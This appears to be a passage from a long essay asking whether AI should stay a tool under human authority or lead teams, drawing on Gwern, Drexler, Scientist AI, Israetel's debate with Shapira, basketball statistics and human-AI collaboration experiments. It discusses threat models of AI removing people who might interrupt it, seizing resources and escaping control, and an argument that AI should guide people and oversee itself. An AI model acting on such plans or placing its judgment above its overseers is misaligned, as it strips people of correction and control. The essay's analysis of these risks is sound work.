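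But chess has a fixed goal that the computer can score. The payment tests check whether payments work, but probably nobody wrote a test for whether the repair preserves a customer's half-finished order. The engineer's 12 minutes are useful mainly where the tests leave something out.

### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern also argues, more ambitiously, that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as quicker. A system that can choose what to look at next learns more than one limited to the data it is given. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no person had ever reached. A robot arm that learned only from recordings of random movements would hardly ever see a successful grip. There is also a short general proof. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so the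 best agent is at least as good as the best tool, assuming it has learned when acting doesn't help.

This argument is persuasive about how to train an AI, but much less so about how to use one. AlphaGo learned by playing, but when it beat Lee Sedol in 2016, it only displayed its moves, and a member of the DeepMind team put the stones on the board. Similarly, a shop could rent a model that learned to program by trial and error and use it only for suggestions. Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list are also choices inside the program, such as which part of an image to process first, and people don't need to approve those to keep their authority over the AI.

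AlphaGo is also an awkward example for the other side, because the man placing the stones didn't choose where they went. If a person carries out every recommendation a system makes, the result is much the same as if the system acted directly. Gwern points out that Google Maps itself is a doubtful example of a tool once you count the drivers. Millions follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and Google adjusts the service according to how much people use it. Together, the software, the drivers and the company form a system that acts on the world to achieve a goal, even though the software only draws lines on a map.

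Gwern also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says a powerful search for plans might find one that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone likely to interrupt. A tool would display this plan, while an agent would carry it out, so Karnofsky's distinction provides some safety, though less if the tool's summary of the plan omits getting rid of people.

### Many services in place of one agent

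Drexler thought both sides had wrongly pictured a single artificial mind that either acts or advises. Real software companies build services, each with a bounded job. In his favourite example, translation, a superb system might need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but its job is to turn one text into another, and the extra knowledge gives it no reason to plot. In the shop, one service might find the fault, another write corrections, a third check what each correction would break, and a fourth install whatever the engineer approves. None would have the job of keeping the shop in business. Some services could develop new ones, so together they might eventually cover nearly every task without anyone building an all-purpose agent.

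He also responds to the concern that humans decide too slowly. He concedes that AI will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. But in strategy, he argues, a good plan matters more than a quick one, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. Under time pressure, a leader could scan the list and make a gut choice. Leaders could also approve a strategy in advance that allows very fast responses, as US nuclear planners have done for decades. He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority and lose little by doing so.

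But whoever writes the list of options has already narrowed the decision. The repair agent does this when it mentions only how long each repair would take, and a leader with a few seconds to choose won't notice what is missing. Drexler would reply that separate AI systems can criticise the options before anyone sees them, which helps as long as the critics don't make the same mistakes as the proposers.

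Drexler's forecast about specialised services has proved partly wrong, because a single general model can now translate a contract, correct code and plan a holiday. Developers can also easily turn a series of bounded tasks into an agent by feeding each result back to the model and asking for the next step. Drexler warned of this kind of danger, writing that his services would make risky agents easier to build and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed more study. His advice on organising the work has held up better. A company can still give an agent one job, with permissions for that job alone, and have a different system check the result.

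### What users did with the choice

Gwern thought the idea that a pure tool might behave like an agent was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 came out in 2020. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, but it could imitate someone pursuing a goal. Since then, whether a model is a tool or an agent has come to depend largely on how people set it up, and companies now sell agents for work that would take a person hours.

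In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic published figures on how much its coding agent, Claude Code, does without approval. The median stretch of work between human messages lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. These are one company's figures for one product, and they are already several months old, but they suggest that people who get used to an agent stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead, which takes less of their time but means they catch some mistakes only after the agent has made them.

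Karnofsky had allowed for something like this, suggesting that a tool could gain more freedom to collect data as experience showed which human checks it could safely skip. He expected any big leap to agents to come from reckless programmers racing for power, and thought that security measures should stop them. Offices followed something closer to his cautious process than to the race, but users often dropped the checks because they were tedious, so a tool could give way to an agent without anyone having to decide on the change.

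### Ways of keeping it an instrument

One radical proposal is to build an AI that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world and a preference for some outcomes over others, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. If asked about the payment service, it would estimate how likely each repair is to work and how likely each is to lose orders, but it would not prefer one repair over another.

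Given the theories and the data, each question has one correct probability, so an ideal version of the system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Real systems would only approximate this, though Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring them closer. They also propose that the system predict what would happen in an imaginary world where its answers have no influence. That deals with the case of Yudkowsky's patient, since the forecast would describe someone who never read it.

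Bengio and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. A user could turn a system that has no goals of its own into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out each answer automatically and feeding the results back in. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm that each question or answer could do and block it above a set threshold, though they add that this would still need the backing of laws and treaties. The same check could screen the actions of ordinary agents. It would work at machine speed, which partly answers Gwern, because the shop could keep a review step without waiting 12 minutes for a person. Someone would still have to set the threshold and stop users from removing the check, so even the proposal closest to a pure tool depends on people continuing to enforce its limits. Scientist AI is also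 still a research plan, and nobody has yet shown that such a system can match the best agents.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely less on the design of the AI than on the controls around it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and argue that people can limit its power without limiting its capability. Other industries already do this by auditing and monitoring their systems, installing automatic cut-outs and giving each component only the permissions it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, and expect much human work to become specifying what AI should do and checking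 that it did.

But companies need a reason to keep these controls when their competitors have dropped them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes to be good business, and that regulators can deal with the industries where this isn't enough. Amazon's response to its December outage fits their account, since it added peer review afterward. Their argument is weaker where someone else bears the harm, such as the shop's customers. They may also underestimate how quickly companies can loosen control in software. A hospital can take years to approve a new machine, but a company can give a coding agent more power by changing one setting.

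In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), MIT economist David Autor and Google's James Manyika divide tools into two kinds. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, work without oversight and have to be almost flawless. Collaboration tools, such as chainsaws and stethoscopes, need a skilled user and only have to help. AI can be either, depending on how people design and use it, but in their view it can't be both at once in the same task.

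They warn about automation that is good but not good enough. When the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 iced over in 2009, the autopilot switched itself off and returned control to pilots who were out of practice at flying by hand, and the aircraft crashed. They contrast this with the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight but doesn't fly the plane. If the display fails, the pilot's hands are already on the controls, and airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres with these displays than with automatic landing. Like the autopilot, a coding agent that works alone for 45 minutes and then asks a sleepy engineer for help hands the problem to someone unready to take over.

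This defence of human control weakens as AI improves, because it depends on automation being unreliable. Autor and Manyika largely accept this. They say that collaboration isn't intrinsically better, that nobody wants to pilot an office lift from floor to floor, and that driving licences may one day be obsolete. Much of their case therefore depends on their guess, made in August 2025, that AI would probably not be ready for full automation for most of the next decade. They also argue that many expert decisions, such as how to care for a cancer patient or remodel a kitchen, have no single right answer, and this would still hold if AI became more reliable, because greater accuracy doesn't settle what the patient or the homeowner wants.

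### What "tool" describes

In the narrow sense, "tool" mostly describes a choice about how to build and use a system. Someone can turn the same model from a tool into an agent just by changing its permissions. Design still matters, because training a model to achieve results by any available means makes it riskier even as an adviser. Scientist AI, if it works, would be much harder to turn into an agent by accident.

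People who deny that AI is a teammate don't need to win this debate, because an AI agent can act on its own and still be an instrument in the ordinary sense, provided that people decide what it is for and can take the job away from it. A lift acts on its own all day, and nobody thinks it has a claim to run the building. People may lose that control over AI, but an agent acting without approval doesn't mean they already have. Those who call AI only a tool are wrong, however, to assume that it will stay one without effort. The shop has to keep it a tool, which takes 12 minutes a repair, and that time will seem more unreasonable with every new model.

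This leaves a gap in the argument for AI leadership. Greater capability gives people stronger reasons to let a system act, but it doesn't make the system a team member with a say of its own. A defender of premise 1 can reply that people ought to give a capable enough AI that say, presumably because it knows better. But this reply assumes that knowing better earns someone a say, which premise 3 was supposed to establish.

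## The novice and the star player

Much of the appeal of premise 3, that a team's most capable member should lead, comes from sport. For example, a nineteen-year-old novice might join a basketball team that includes the best player in the world. The star sees gaps in the defence before they open and has won hundreds of games by acting on what he sees. The novice passes when the star calls for the ball, and runs where the star points without asking why. If the novice insisted on directing the attack because he is as much a member of the team as anyone, the team would lose games. Deferring isn't humiliating, because the novice wants to win and following the star is his best way of doing it.

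Supporters of AI leadership can then argue that the gap in skill between people and AI could be much larger. The star is better than the novice, but he still tires, gets injured and misreads plays. A future AI might be better than any person at nearly everything a team does. If the smaller gap makes it foolish for the novice to insist on leading, the larger one should make it even more foolish for people to insist on leading AI.

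### Being guided by AI

Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who founded a fitness software company, holds the view behind this comparison, though he doesn't make it himself. In Shapira's *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (2026), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, he predicts that AI will become substantially smarter than people within several years. He thinks people should then ask how to prepare for "being guided by the AI" in their own best interest, instead of what to tell it. He expects those who accept its guidance early to do much better, and he compares those who refuse to people who had no iPhone until 2013. The host, Liron Shapira, fears that AI will escape human control and perhaps kill everyone, but he agrees on this point and advises people to get good at taking advice.

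Someone who takes advice still makes the decision, but Israetel goes further and expects people to give superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, whole jobs to do by itself. He worries more about people controlling such a system than about the system controlling itself, because he thinks it would be more ethical than we are. He also thinks it would be safer, and points out that human programmers overlooked some software flaws for 25 years and that a driver who keeps grabbing the wheel of a good self-driving car makes the journey more dangerous.

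Shapira accepts much of this too. If a superintelligent system already has the right aims, he says, people shouldn't insert themselves where it does better without them. But he doubts that every such system will have those aims. He compares an AI to a car, whose engine is separate from its steering. If the steering is faulty, a more powerful engine gets the passengers to the wrong place faster, and a single superhuman system with faulty steering could cause a catastrophe. Israetel replies that a system that wise would notice the fault, just as a man who may feel a flash of anger when a six-year-old bumps into him sees at once that he has no reason to hurt her. Shapira answers that a serial killer might also ask himself whether he has a reason to hurt someone, and decide to go ahead.

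Shapira has the stronger argument here. In his terms, an AI's engine lets it know that its aim differs from what its designers wanted, and its steering determines whether it cares about the difference. The novice can usually ignore this problem because he has good reason to believe that the star player is trying to win the same game.

### What makes the novice's deference sensible

That belief is fairly safe because the star's pay and reputation depend on winning, and the crowd can see when he starts chasing points for himself. Israetel gives two reasons to expect something similar of AI. First, companies build good aims into their systems from the start, and today's chatbots already seem to him kinder than most people. Second, he argues that a superintelligent system able to rewrite its own aims would help people flourish out of pure self-interest, because it would want to study human society,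 the most complex thing within reach. The second reason is a poor basis for deference. Israetel himself allows that the system might turn the planet into computer chips after recording the Earth in enough detail, with humanity by then living on as software. A star who kept the novice on the team to study him would be pursuing his own goal, even if the novice benefited for years.

Basketball also has a score that everyone accepts. The star knows better than the novice how to score, but neither can change what a basket is worth. In the online shop, the engineer and the agent have no agreed measure of how many minutes of lost sales equal one lost order. Israetel hopes to ask superintelligent AI what it means to be a good person, and he expects it to eventually align people's values with its own, better ones. If the star could also decide what counts as a basket, the novice could not find out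 that following him had been a mistake.

The novice knows how good the star is because he has watched the star play for years against opponents who were trying to stop him. The agent's record of nine correct diagnoses in ten covers only one kind of fault, and its developer may replace it with a new version before it has worked a full season. But copies of the same model have the same skills, so thousands of shops could pool their records and learn as much about the model in a week as they would learn about an athlete in years.

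It is harder to learn how a system would behave with much more power than it has had. Basketball has a similar problem. *The price of anarchy in basketball*, by the physicist Brian Skinner (2009), examines how a player's accuracy changes with the number of shots he takes. Great players rarely take less than a tenth of their team's shots and mediocre ones rarely take more than half, so we can't tell from the statistics what either would do in the other's place. Likewise, if the engineer has approved all the agent's plans, the shop has no record of what the agent does when nobody can refuse them.

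The stakes are limited too. If the novice is wrong about the star, the team loses some games and tries again next season. A shop with good backups is in much the same position. Shapira fears a mistake that nobody can undo, because the system has already seized resources and defends itself. Israetel answers that a superintelligent system has "permanent other tries", since it constantly monitors its own actions. But those tries belong to the system, and Israetel agrees that people could not stop a superintelligent AI that really wanted to kill them.

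A novice who dislikes the arrangement can ask for a transfer or give up basketball. The engineer can resign, and the shop can stop renting the agent. Leaving becomes harder if every other shop uses the same agent, and Israetel assumes in his remark about the iPhone that people who decline AI's guidance will be much worse off. If one system ran the economy and the army, people would have no alternative to switch to.

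The coach can also bench the star. The novice can't, but deferring to the star is safer for him because the coach is watching and can step in. AI companies can still withdraw a faulty model and release another, which Shapira says is easy today but won't stay easy. Israetel expects the checking to continue, but with superintelligent AI doing it in place of people, so AI would decide when to bench AI. As another safeguard, he expects there to be many such systems, so that any one that turned on people would have to fight all the rest. That could work if the systems don't share the same faults and the others want to protect people.

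In the online shop example, most of these conditions hold well enough for the engineer to let the agent look for the fault. Several of them fail as AI becomes more powerful. A system that can do more can usually do more damage, becomes harder to live without and may become harder to switch off. A wider gap in capability therefore removes some of the conditions that made deferring safe, even though in the comparison it counts as a stronger reason to defer.

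### The other people who run a team

Following the star's calls during a game is also a small part of being led. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) describes some of how the National Basketball Association (NBA) divides up the other parts. Coaches teach, motivate and decide which players to rest. The front office chooses players and trainers. Owners pay for all of it. The league approves sales of teams, controls how many teams may enter and limits what they can spend on players. The table adds the captain and gives a rough equivalent of each position in the online shop.

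| Position | What the holder decides | Who usually gets it | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | What to do with the ball | The best player | The agent, while it looks for the fault |
| Captain | Little in basketball; in cricket, who bowls and where the fielders stand | A player whom the others will follow | The engineer on call |
| Coach | Who plays, who rests and which plays to use | A former player, or someone who never played at that level | The manager who divides work between staff and agent |
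| General manager | Which players to hire and trade | An executive | Whoever chooses the agent and sets its permissions |
| Owner | The budget, who runs the team and whether to sell it | Whoever bought the team | The shop's owners |
| League | The rules, the number of teams and the limits on pay | Officials who answer to the teams' owners | Lawmakers and regulators |

Only the first position automatically goes to the best player. Of the 68 NBA coaches whom Goodall and colleagues studied, 16 had been all-stars, the players picked each year for a showcase game, and 26 had never played in the league. In 1980, England's cricket selectors made their star, Ian Botham, captain. He won none of his twelve Test matches in charge. Mike Brearley, a much less gifted batsman, took over during the 1981 series against Australia, and Botham, with only his own game to think about, played some of the best cricket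 of his life. Botham's record as captain is less damning than it sounds, because nine of the twelve matches were against the West Indies, then the strongest side in the world.

Stars sometimes have more say than their position gives them. A player the team can't replace can demand a new coach and often get one. One copy of a model is easy to replace with another, so an AI agent itself has less bargaining power than a star, but its developer may have a great deal. For example, a shop that can't take payments without the agent has to accept a price rise from the developer.

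A defender of premise 3 can apply it to one position at a time. The best player should play, the best coach should coach and the best judge of talent should hire, and AI may one day be best at all of these. This makes the premise more plausible, because it no longer treats skill with the ball as proof of skill at anything else. But it doesn't cover the last two rows. An owner has the final say because he bought the team, and league officials have authority because the clubs agreed to it. To put AI in those positions, a defender would have to argue that knowing better gives a right to command, and there is no example of that in sport.

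### Whether stars lead well

Evidence suggests that, in coaching at least, having been a great player helps. Goodall and colleagues collected data on 219 NBA coach-seasons from 1996–97 to 2002–03, counting each season of each coach once. Teams coached by former all-stars won 53.3% of their regular-season games, compared with 48.8% for teams whose coaches had played in the NBA without becoming all-stars and 44.5% for teams whose coaches had never played there. They estimate that a typical former all-star is worth about six more places in a league of 29 teams than a coach who never played in the NBA.

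The link between playing and coaching remained when Goodall and colleagues allowed for the possibility that good teams might have hired famous coaches. They controlled for each team's player pay, as a measure of talent, and for lasting differences between teams. They also used the fact that coaches tend to favour places they have ties to. If a former all-star coaches a team because he was born or went to college in that state, the team's quality is less likely to explain why he is there.

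Their comparisons of teams before and after a change of coach are more revealing. A team's winning percentage fell by 2.2 points on average under a new coach who had never played in the NBA, and rose by 3.0 to 3.5 points under a former NBA player. The rise was about the same whether or not the former player had been an all-star, and the two groups also did about equally well in the playoffs. So there is stronger evidence that a coach should have played at the top level than that he should have been a star there.

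The study also covers only people who became coaches and doesn't explain who becomes one. A retired star who gets a coaching job has probably persuaded someone that he can teach, so the figures don't show how well a team would do under a star picked at random. It is also hard to know how much any coach contributes. Berri, Leeds and colleagues, who also studied the NBA, warn that firms may give managers credit for what their workers achieved.

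Goodall's later book *Credible* extends the argument to other workplaces and reports that American hospitals run by physicians outperform those run by general managers. Running a hospital well may require an understanding of medicine, but that doesn't mean it requires the best surgeon on staff. MEL Magazine compared her basketball findings with two famous cases. Steve Kerr, a useful player but never a star, was Coach of the Year for 2015–16, while Michael Jordan had a poor reputation as an executive and a spotty record of choosing players as an owner. Two cases can't overturn an average, and Jordan's job was different from Kerr's, but premise 3 without the repair would imply that Jordan should have had every job on the team.

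Companies have often come close to following that rule. The Peter Principle is the idea that firms keep promoting people for doing well in their present job until they reach a job they do badly. Benson, Li and Shue looked for this pattern in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), using performance records of sales workers at 131 firms. The records covered 38,843 workers, of whom 1,553 became managers, according to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019). Benson and colleagues found evidence consistent with the principle. Firms gave a lot of weight to how well people sold when choosing managers, even though the best worker isn't always the best candidate.

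Selling well doesn't make someone a bad manager. But a mediocre salesperson who gets promoted probably had another strength, such as a talent for helping colleagues, whereas a brilliant one may have got the job on sales alone. Firms may still have a reason to promote their best sellers. As Fin24 explains, the hope of promotion may make everyone sell harder, though a firm could get the same effect by paying commission. An AI agent doesn't need the prospect of promotion or commission to keep it working, so a shop can judge it purely on how well it would manage.

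The two studies are compatible. A basketball team chooses its coach from people who stopped playing long ago, many of whom have since worked as assistants or coached elsewhere, so it can judge them on more than their playing. A sales firm choosing among its current staff mostly has their sales figures. Knowing the work well seems to help people who can lead, but it is weak evidence that someone can. Before letting the agent direct her, the engineer would want evidence of how well it directs people, which someone could get by testing it.

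She would also want to know whether the agent can teach. Goodall and colleagues suggest that expert coaches succeed partly by passing on what they know. They cite a study of Pat Summitt, a hugely successful college basketball coach, which classed 48% of her 3,296 recorded actions as instruction. An agent that can't explain how it finds faults may be a superb player, but people won't improve much by working with it.

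### How often to pass to the star

Skinner showed that the novice could hurt the team by passing to the star whenever the star has the better chance of scoring. A player's shots usually get worse the more he takes, because defenders learn to crowd him.

An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose the star scores 1.2 − 0.6x points per possession when he takes a share x of the team's shots. If he shoots rarely he averages almost 1.2, and if he takes every shot he averages 0.6. His teammates average 0.8 however often they shoot. The team's average is then:

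x(1.2 − 0.6x) + (1 − x)(0.8) = 0.8 + 0.4x − 0.6x²

| Star's share of the shots | Star's points per possession | Team's points per possession |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.800 |
| One third | 1.0 | 0.867 |
| Two thirds | 0.8 | 0.800 |
| All | 0.6 | 0.600 |

The team does best when the star takes a third of the shots, even though he still scores more per shot than his teammates at that point. Every extra shot he takes lets the defence adjust to him, which makes all his other shots slightly worse. With that loss included, an extra shot by the star adds 1.2 − 1.2x points, where x is his share of the shots. This falls to his teammates' 0.8 when x is one third. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) gives the general rule that a team should use each option until one more use of any of them would add the same amount. If teammates instead pass to the star whenever his chances are better than theirs,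 he ends up with two thirds of the shots, and the team scores no more than it would without him.

Skinner took the idea from research on traffic. Ten drivers can choose between a wide road that always takes ten minutes and an alley that takes one minute for each car in it. The alley is never slower, so all ten take it and spend ten minutes each. If five had taken each road, the average would have been seven and a half minutes. Researchers call the difference the price of anarchy, and avoiding it takes someone who can look at all the drivers at once.

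He then applied the method to a real player, Ray Allen, using season averages from Allen's career. He measured accuracy by true shooting percentage, which is half the points scored per shot, and assumed that Allen's teammates would shoot at 50%. Passing to Allen whenever he had the better chance would give him about 40% of the shots and leave the team at 50%. The best share was about 20%, no more than anyone else's, and it raised the team to 52.5%. NBA teams typically differed from the league average by about 1.6 points that season, so this gain would be substantial.

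Skinner also invented a play in which the team does better without one of its key players. With the centre involved, and everyone choosing the best option at each moment, the play succeeds 33% of the time. If he is injured and the two guards play without him, it succeeds 37.5% of the time. Under the best plan, the team keeps him but spreads the work differently, and the play succeeds 43% of the time.

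These are calculations about simplified teams. Skinner stated that he had no hard statistical evidence for them, and that his conclusions might be weaker if the defence could choose whom to guard. Singh (2023), in *Optimizing performance in Basketball*, used similar methods and also concluded that giving the shot to the best player may not maximise a team's score, but this result also comes from a model that was not tested in real games.

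Even if the models are right, they are a stronger argument against always passing to the star than against following his calls. A star who understood the arithmetic would often tell the novice to shoot. To do that, he would have to consider the whole game, which is normally the coach's job. A player thinking about the next shot may not do so.

### A star that doesn't tire

The star's share has a limit because he scores less per shot as he shoots more. An AI agent doesn't get tired, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once, so for much work its performance may barely drop as it takes on more. If the star in the example scored 1.2 points per shot however often he shot, the team would do best by giving him every shot. For a task like finding faults in a payment service, then, the example gives people no reason to keep some of the work for themselves.

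Economists have another reason for giving the weaker player something to do. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time and should spend it where its lead is greatest. Israetel thinks this would give superintelligent AI a reason to cooperate with people. Shapira objects that the law assumes the stronger party can't take the weaker one's land and build its own factory there. Israetel replies that conquest takes resources too, but he concedes that what people can offer will be "very tiny" by about 2040. Even if the law does apply, it concerns the division of work rather than authority, so a star may benefit from letting the novice fetch rebounds without giving him any say in how the team plays.

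For some work, the returns may still fall as AI does more of it. The engineers probably first gave the agent the faults it handles best, so its success rate of nine in ten may drop as it gets harder ones. Returns may also fall when a task has opponents. Card fraudsters study a shop's defences much as defenders study a shooter, and a trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the rest. A shop can check for this by tracking whether the agent's success rate falls as its share of the work grows.

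Teams also let novices shoot so that they will be ready when the star retires. An agent never retires, although its developer may replace it with a better one, so the shop may see no point in letting junior engineers practise on real faults. After a few years without that practice, nobody on the staff would know enough to tell when the agent was doing bad work, and the shop would have little idea when to use its power to take the agent off the job.

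## Who should decide when people and AI work together: the experiments

If the most capable member of a team should lead, a person working with a better AI should get worse results by making the final decision than by leaving it to the AI. The evidence from sport and sales on this is only indirect, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people do a task alone and with AI, and some of these also measure the AI alone.

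### When a person has the last word

A pair's result can look good or bad depending on the comparison. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, set out two comparisons, where P is performance, H is the human and A is the AI:

Help to the human = P(H + A) − P(H)

Synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose the engineer in the online shop finds 60% of faults alone, the agent finds 90% alone, and together they find 80%. The agent has helped her a lot, but the shop would have found more faults by using the agent alone.

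*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It converted the results to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, a fairly large gap, but 0.23 lower than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

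The average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over the person alone. When the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Both patterns appeared in one experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

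The last word becomes harder to use well as the AI improves. In every hundred disagreements, the shop's agent is right in 90, and suppose the engineer is right in the other ten. If she wrongly overrules the agent in 5% of the cases where it is right, she spoils 4.5 repairs. To break even, she has to correct 4.5 of the agent's ten mistakes. If the agent improved to being right in 99 of every hundred disagreements, the same rate of mistaken overruling would spoil about five repairs, and she could save at most one.

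This seems to support premise 3. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision, and the pairs did worse than the AI alone when the person was worse at the task than the AI. But an AI working alone isn't leading anybody, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a pair would do if the AI heard the person's opinion and then decided. They are a good reason to let that AI spot fake reviews without human involvement. Jadad uses the category "Pure AI" for tasks like this, where human participation would make the outcome worse, and gives high-speed share trading as an example.

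The type of task matters too. Most of the experiments had people choose from a fixed set of options, and in those the pairs trailed the better party by 0.27. When people wrote or drew something, the pairs were 0.19 ahead, but that lead is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

### Newer systems, and doctors who had one

Much of the AI in those experiments could only classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) returned to the question using only studies of generative AI. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI trailed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

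The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of this process, so some individual figures may be wrong. Still, nearly all the studies were new, and the overall pattern was the same as in 2024. The analysis also lags behind the best current models because it includes only peer-reviewed work. If those models have pulled further ahead of people, giving people the final say may now do more harm.

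One of its findings suggests that a single leader may not be best. Pairs did better, by both comparisons, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation, and that experiments that divided the work may differ in other ways. In 2024 they found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Researchers had spent years testing whether people should accept an AI's answer, but had hardly tested giving each party its own questions.

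People may gain little from working with a more capable AI, as a medical trial illustrates. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with the usual reference materials alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

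On this test, GPT-4 diagnosed better than the doctors, but they gained almost nothing from using it. That could be a reason to let the AI diagnose, or to teach doctors how to use it, since the researchers had worked on their own instructions to GPT-4 and the doctors had no such training. The trial also didn't test whether GPT-4 could examine a patient, ask questions and decide which answers to write down, because the cases came as summaries from someone who had already done this.

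### Product ideas and advertisements

Much office work has no answer key, so researchers rely on judges or customers to assess it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Judges rated the ideas. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Working with AI therefore helped individuals at least as much as working with a human colleague. Adding a colleague to someone who already had AI raised the average score very little, though pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an idea in the top tenth.

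The AI deserved to be called a "teammate" here because it contributed what a colleague would have, and it did so without being in charge. People decided what to ask it and what to hand in. None of the four groups was an AI working alone, so the trial can't show whether the people's choices made its ideas better or worse.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements for a think tank, either with another person or with an AI agent that could chat and edit the shared work. In the first version of the paper, they reported 60% higher productivity per worker in the pairs with an agent. Those pairs also wrote better text, but pairs of people made better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, where they received about five million views, those from the two kinds of pairs performed about equally well.

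Someone applying premise 3 to this job would have to consider the text and images separately, giving the text to the agent and the images to a person. Giving the images to a person will probably stop being good advice as image models improve.

### Whether a person still adds anything in chess

The gap between people and machines in chess has had decades to grow, and the results are easy to score. Even so, only seven of the 84 groups of studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped for 2023 to 2026 tested whether people and AI did better together than either did alone, and none of the seven studied a language model.

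The best evidence for human-computer pairs, often called centaurs, comes from eight "freestyle" chess tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. Entrants could be people, programs or pairs in which the person made the final decision. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a pair consistently took first place, although the programs were already stronger than any human. This is a counterexample to premise 3, because the weaker player made the final decision and the pair still beat the stronger player alone. But the winners were the best of many pairs, and other people in these years were already losing games by spoiling the computer's play.

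*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same chess players in ordinary tournaments, in pairs with engines (chess programs) and in tournaments between engines. Skill at working with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. The shop's best fault-finder might therefore not be the best person to supervise the agent.

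Correspondence chess, in which players take days over each move and may use engines, shows what has happened since. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win by finding moves that the programs of the time had missed. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move, which he says was "human inspired and computer confirmed". The move seems to lose a piece and only proves strong several moves later. He then won the 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. He blames the narrow margin on engines based on neural networks, which he thinks have left people little to exploit except slow manoeuvring in blocked positions.

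The next final had 126 draws and ten wins, according to Tani (2025) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, written for the International Correspondence Chess Federation. All ten wins followed the sudden death of one player, and the ten people who had drawn all their other games shared the title. In the final after that, 54% of the games had ended by August 2026, all in draws, according to Tani (2026) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

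These results suggest that differences between people have stopped affecting the outcome at this level, but they don't prove that people now add nothing. No engine entered on its own for comparison, and two pairs that both gained from having a person would still draw with each other. There may also be nothing left to add in chess, because a game can end in a draw however well both sides play. A shop can usually find some way to serve its customers better, so a person could contribute there for longer.

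People have also used the stronger player as a teacher. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that were absent from human games, and showed four elite grandmasters positions illustrating them. The grandmasters' play in such positions improved, and they could then decide for themselves without the program.

### Choosing who makes the next move

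Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how much skill at a task helps in deciding who should act, using a team of two chess programs. Maia had learned from human games and played like a strong amateur. Leela had learned only by playing against itself. At every turn each proposed a move, and if they disagreed, a "manager" chose between them. With each manager, the team played 1,000 games against the same opponent, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

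| Who chose the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela, playing alone | 0.35 |
| Maia, playing alone | 0.40 |
| A strong chess engine as manager, looking one move ahead | 0.48 |
| The same engine at its best as manager | 0.50 |
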